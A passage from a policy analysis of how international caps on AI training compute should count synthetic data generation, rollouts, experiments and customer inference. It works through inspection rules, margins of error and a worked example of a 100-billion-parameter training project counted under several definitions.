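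Erben and colleagues oppose large reductions in the EU threshold for a related reason. They argue that if developers keep improving the same base models with post-training that takes little compute, a much lower threshold would burden many ordinary developers and still fail to identify the most capable models. It might also need a cut-off date to avoid catching older, weaker systems. The burden would be greater under a cap, because a developer who crosses the line must stop and cannot simply file a notice.

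Leaving compute out of the count works better when it produced resources that all developers can use equally. If everyone may train on the same open datasets and learn from the same open teacher model, leaving out the compute behind them favours no particular developer, and states can lower the cap by the same amount for everyone to compensate. A private teacher model gives its owner an advantage that a common reduction can't offset. Whether a resource is public or private therefore matters more here than whether the compute was used for training or for generating text.

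### How the treatments compare

| | Declaration | Formula | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Full if developers are honest and keep good records | Approximate, with large errors for unusual projects | The entry is missing, and a lower cap helps only if developers are alike |
| Resistance to false reports | Weak unless witnesses or a second set of records exist | Good if inspectors can measure z themselves | Complete for the entry, but developers may relabel other work to fit it |
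| Secrecy | Moderate, until an inspector challenges a figure | High, unless the developer opens its records to lower the charge | Highest |
| Cost | Record-keeping, mostly for honest developers | Lost allowance wherever k is too high | A lower cap for everyone |
| Disputes | Whether a figure is false or merely mistaken | The value of k, during negotiation and at each revision | The size of the reduction, and which work belongs to the omitted entry |

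States would argue over multipliers and reductions mostly before the agreement takes effect, when either side can still walk away without accusing the other of cheating. Disputes over declared figures would come later, and challenging a figure amounts to accusing the state that declared it of cheating. This is a reason for rivals to prefer formulas to declarations, though a state whose developers rely heavily on synthetic data will press for a low multiplier on it, and its rival will press for a high one.

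### A rule that mixes all three

States could choose how to treat each entry according to the evidence available, rather than apply one treatment to the whole count. The principle would be that no developer should get a lower count by withholding evidence. The version below is based on the arguments above and has no published source.

| Kind of computation | Treatment | If the evidence is missing |
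|---|---|---|
| Updates and rollouts in a declared run | Measure from code and re-run samples | The developer may not start the run |
| Synthetic data made on site | Declare, with complete generation logs | Charge the hours as unexplained |
| Data bought from another developer | Declare, with the seller's records | Charge by retained tokens, at a high multiplier |
| Customer inference | Leave out once the customers confirm it, unless the developer trains on the answers | Charge the hours as unexplained |
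| All other chip-hours | Formula | Not applicable |
| Open datasets and open teachers | Leave out, with a lower cap | Treat as private |

The rule works as intended for a developer with complete logs, since the compute counted against its allowance is roughly what it used. A developer with confidential customers can keep their work private if it accepts having compute for that work counted against its own allowance. If those customers take up 10 per cent of the hours at the 10,000-chip site, about 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP is counted over 90 days, which leaves most of a 10²⁵ FLOP allowance. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same developer could not train at all. Developers under a low cap therefore need either very complete records or separate sites for training and for customers.

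The rule is weakest against work with a false explanation. A developer could set up a company, sell it inference, and train on the answers. The requests would be real computation by the declared model, so re-running them would reveal nothing wrong, and the hours would count as explained. Inspectors would have to examine the customers. If 5 per cent of customer hours belonged to fictitious companies, a random sample of 50 hours would have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Inspectors might still fail to recognise the company as fictitious, especially if a government helped to create it.

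The compute used to produce data from outside the agreement is also hard to verify. Inspectors can still examine the training set and count compute by retained tokens. However, if a seller discards 99 tokens for each one it keeps, all but the highest multiplier could give too low a count. States could ban such data from large runs, which would be easier to enforce than an estimate of its compute, provided inspectors could recognise the data.

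Treating some kinds of compute differently from others also creates more boundaries to argue about. Erben and colleagues advise against excluding particular techniques, because developers would have to put tracked and untracked work on separate hardware, which may slow communication between the two. An agreement could require that separation and accept the lost efficiency, since separate hardware would also make inspection simpler.

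### What trial inspections could show

Trials could replace several of the guesses in these calculations with measurements. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and red teaming, and suggest starting with voluntary commitments by companies and partnerships with government AI institutes. Amodo wants a red team that controls the test plan and publishes its results, including negative ones. To test a counting rule, the red team could hide known amounts of data generation at a working site, with none in some rounds, and inspectors would estimate the total without knowing how much was hidden.

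It would be useful to know what share of chip-hours an honest operator cannot explain. At the 10,000-chip site, a share of 2 per cent would add about 6 × 10²³ FLOP over 90 days, which is small enough to tolerate under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. If honest operators typically left 15 per cent unexplained, that would add 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly half the cap, and states would need better logs before they could use the presumption.

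Trials could also collect acceptance rates from many data-generation projects. If most developers kept between one token in five and one in 15, a single multiplier would be wrong by a factor of two or less for nearly all of them. If the range ran from one in two to one in 200, retained tokens would be a poor basis for the count, and states should rely on logs and chip-hours instead. To test declarations, the red team could ask a few staff to falsify a figure and note whether interviews or records exposed the inconsistency, if either did.

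Small trials would leave considerable doubt. Even if inspectors found the hidden work in all 20 rounds of a trial, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Volunteers at a cooperative company also face none of the pressure that a government can put on its own citizens. Trials can show how well the records and multipliers work, but they provide much less evidence about whether an employee in a rival state would report a false one.

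## One training project counted under each definition

Suppose a developer is building a model with 10¹¹ (100 billion) parameters under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, the ban threshold in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. All of the project's inputs are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and to put the developer close to the cap.

| Entry | Tokens | FLOP per token | Compute (FLOP) |
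|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 6 × 10¹¹ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating synthetic data | 5 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ |
| Rollouts | 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement-learning updates | 10¹² | 6 × 10¹¹ | 6 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning | 10¹¹ | 6 × 10¹¹ | 6 × 10²² |
| Abandoned runs and experiments | Varies | Varies | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |

A private model of the same size generates the synthetic data. The developer keeps a tenth of it, or 5 × 10¹² tokens, which makes up a third of the pre-training text. Automatic checks score the rollouts, so there is no reward model to count.

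The whole project would take about 98 days on 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision, including 28 days to update the released model's parameters. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Miotti and colleagues would limit processing speed to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. A cluster of 10,000 H100s is just within that limit.

### Four totals for the same model

The narrowest count, one reading of Scher and colleagues' definition of a training run, includes only parameter updates. Erben and colleagues would add the rollouts, because rollouts depend on the model's current state. The European Commission (2025) would also add the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples. Dean and Larsen would have the developer account for everything, including abandoned runs and experiments.

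| What counts | Total (FLOP) | Compared with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter updates | 9.66 × 10²⁴ | 3% under |
| Updates and rollouts | 1.17 × 10²⁵ | 17% over |
| Updates, rollouts and private synthetic data | 2.17 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 times the cap |
| All development compute | 3.37 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 times the cap |

The project is legal only under the narrowest count, and adding only the rollouts to that count makes it illegal. The developer might avoid this by generating the rollouts before the run, saving the best and training on them later. Erben and colleagues' test could then treat them as reusable data, and the total would fall back to 9.66 × 10²⁴ FLOP, even though the chips would have done the same amount of computation.

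The largest total is about 3.5 times the smallest, while the highest ban threshold in the proposals is a thousand times the lowest. Pre-training alone would use nine times the allowance under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, while all development compute together would use 3.4 per cent of a 10²⁷ cap. For projects with these proportions, the definition affects whether the project complies only if the updates use between about 29 and 100 per cent of the cap. Many developers would probably be in that range, since they would have good reason to train as close to the limit as possible.

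Whether rollouts count would matter more if post-training had its own limit. Scher and colleagues' draft sets that limit at a tenth of the main one, which would be 10²⁴ FLOP here. Fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning updates take 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP, so the developer would comply if rollouts were excluded. Counting rollouts would bring post-training to 2.66 × 10²⁴ FLOP and break the limit, even if the developer had shortened pre-training to stay under the main cap.

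The two broadest totals depend on further choices. The European Commission leaves out experiments that improve a model only through what people learn from them. If half of the 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP went to an automated search whose results fed directly into the model, the Commission's total could rise from 2.17 × 10²⁵ to 2.77 × 10²⁵ FLOP. None of the four totals includes the compute used to train the model that wrote the synthetic data. If that took another 9.66 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Aguirre's causal count would be about 3.13 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming a person had discarded the trial models.

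The allowance for experiments may also be too small. Updates make up 29 per cent of this project's compute, compared with the 9.6 per cent of spending that Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI's final training runs. If updates made up only 9.6 per cent of the FLOP here, all development compute would total about 10²⁶ FLOP. That is probably too high, because spending overstates the FLOP used in experiments.

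Dean and Larsen's accounts record chip-hours, which would give reinforcement learning more weight than a FLOP count does. Rollouts and their updates account for 8 per cent of the project's FLOP. If the chips ran at 10 per cent utilisation during reinforcement learning and 40 per cent otherwise, this work would account for 25 per cent of the chip-hours.

### A 30 per cent margin of error

Applied to each total, the European Commission's 30 per cent margin gives these ranges:

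| What counts | 30% lower | 30% higher | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter updates | 6.76 × 10²⁴ | 1.26 × 10²⁵ | Uncertain |
| Updates and rollouts | 8.16 × 10²⁴ | 1.52 × 10²⁵ | Uncertain |
| Updates, rollouts and private synthetic data | 1.52 × 10²⁵ | 2.82 × 10²⁵ | Over |
| All development compute | 2.36 × 10²⁵ | 4.38 × 10²⁵ | Over |

Even with the narrowest count, we can't tell whether this developer is under the cap if its estimate may be off by 30 per cent. To be sure of staying under the cap, the developer would have to lower its reported figure to about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would mean removing 3.3 trillion tokens, or 22 per cent of the text, from pre-training.

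Comparing two estimates would not necessarily help. Suppose the architecture-based estimate of the updates is 9.66 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the hardware-based estimate is about 7 per cent higher, the geometric mean that Erben and colleagues recommend reaches the cap. If it is 1.4 times as high, the average gap they found, the geometric mean is 1.14 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The harmonic mean, which the annex to their study recommends instead, would be 1.13 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the hardware-based estimate is lower by the same factor, both means fall to about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the developer is under the cap.

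The two broadest totals stay above the cap throughout the 30 per cent range. However, they include the entries inspectors are least able to confirm, and the error in those entries could be much larger than 30 per cent.

### When inspectors see only the retained data

Suppose the developer has no generation logs, and inspectors can examine only the finished training set. They find 5 × 10¹² synthetic tokens and know the size of the model that wrote them. Generating those tokens took (5 × 10¹² tokens) × (2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token) = 10²⁴ FLOP, but the inspectors have to assume how many more tokens the developer generated and discarded.

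| Assumed share of tokens kept | Compute counted for synthetic data | Total with updates and rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10²⁴ | 1.27 × 10²⁵ |
| 50% | 2 × 10²⁴ | 1.37 × 10²⁵ |
| 10% | 10²⁵ | 2.17 × 10²⁵ |
| 1% | 10²⁶ | 1.12 × 10²⁶ |

Changing the assumption from 10 to 100 per cent cuts the entry from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP. The 1 per cent case is also plausible. Erben and colleagues point out that a developer might keep the best of ten answers or the best of 100, and an inspector looking at the retained answers may be unable to tell which.

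The assumption doesn't change the result for this project, because updates and rollouts already exceed the cap, but it could for a slightly smaller one. If the developer shortened pre-training to 10¹³ tokens, updates and rollouts would total 8.66 × 10²⁴ FLOP, leaving 1.34 × 10²⁴ FLOP for synthetic data. With the same 5 × 10¹² retained tokens, the project would pass only if states assumed that the developer had kept at least 75 per cent of what it generated. The developer actually kept 10 per cent, so passing the project would be a mistake.

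The developer could also publish the dataset, and the European Commission's rule would then exempt the dataset. This would lower the original project's total from 2.17 × 10²⁵ to 1.17 × 10²⁵ FLOP, whatever the acceptance rate.

### Exempting small entries

The 20 per cent certificate that Erben and colleagues propose for smaller techniques could cover this project's rollouts and fine-tuning. Together these use 2.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 17.7 per cent of the 1.17 × 10²⁵ total for updates and rollouts. Excluding them would leave 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, moving the project from 17 per cent over the cap to 4 per cent under it.

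A regulator could still require this developer to count its rollouts, but it would first have to suspect that they mattered. If states instead assumed the developer had used the whole exemption and divided the remaining count by 0.8, the result would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the cap again.

A smaller exemption would do less harm here. The Frontier Model Forum's 5 per cent exemption would cover the fine-tuning, which is 0.5 per cent of the same total, but not the rollouts or the reinforcement-learning updates, so the count would stay at about 1.16 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

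Rollouts are 6 per cent of the compute in this project. Ignoring an activity of that size, as Westover and Sheffield might, would have only a modest effect on a limit on the share of compute used for capability work. Under a cap, however, whether the project is legal can depend on whether that 6 per cent is counted.

### A developer that uses no synthetic data

Suppose a second developer runs the same project without synthetic data. It replaces the retained synthetic tokens with another 5 × 10¹² tokens of human-written text, and everything else is the same.

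| What counts | With synthetic data | Without synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter updates | 9.66 × 10²⁴ | 9.66 × 10²⁴ |
| Updates and rollouts | 1.17 × 10²⁵ | 1.17 × 10²⁵ |
| Updates, rollouts and private synthetic data | 2.17 × 10²⁵ | 1.17 × 10²⁵ |
| All development compute | 3.37 × 10²⁵ | 2.37 × 10²⁵ |

If the count leaves out data generation, the two developers look identical, although the first has used 10²⁵ FLOP more. States might try to correct for this by lowering the cap. If they count only updates and rollouts but want the total including data generation to stay below 10²⁵ FLOP, they have to allow for the first developer, which uses 46 per cent of that total for data generation. The cap on updates and rollouts would then be about 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The next table shows the result if each developer trains right up to the cap and keeps the proportions of its original project.

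| Cap on updates and rollouts | Total with synthetic data | Total without synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 1.86 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 7.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.39 × 10²⁵ | 7.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 5.4 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 5.4 × 10²⁴ |

No cap in the table limits both developers to the 10²⁵ FLOP that states intended, and the middle cap is wrong for both. The highest cap is right for the second developer but lets the first use 86 per cent more than intended. The lowest is right for the first developer but holds the second to about half of the intended total. The second developer could then pre-train on only about 6.9 trillion tokens, compared with 12.9 trillion under the highest cap.

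The lowest cap may not restrain the first developer either, since the developer doesn't have to keep the same proportions. It could cut its updates and rollouts to 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and still use 10²⁵ FLOP to generate data, for a total of 1.54 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

States could instead try to equalise capability, but they would need to know how much the synthetic data improved the model. If it helped as much as 10 per cent more counted compute, a cap of about 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP would offset the advantage. If it helped as much as doubling the counted compute, the cap would have to be 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Either cap would also reduce the allowance of the second developer, which didn't have the advantage. Separate caps for the two kinds of developer would avoid this, but inspectors would then have to find out who generates data and roughly how much. States had left data generation out of the count because inspectors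 could not confirm it.
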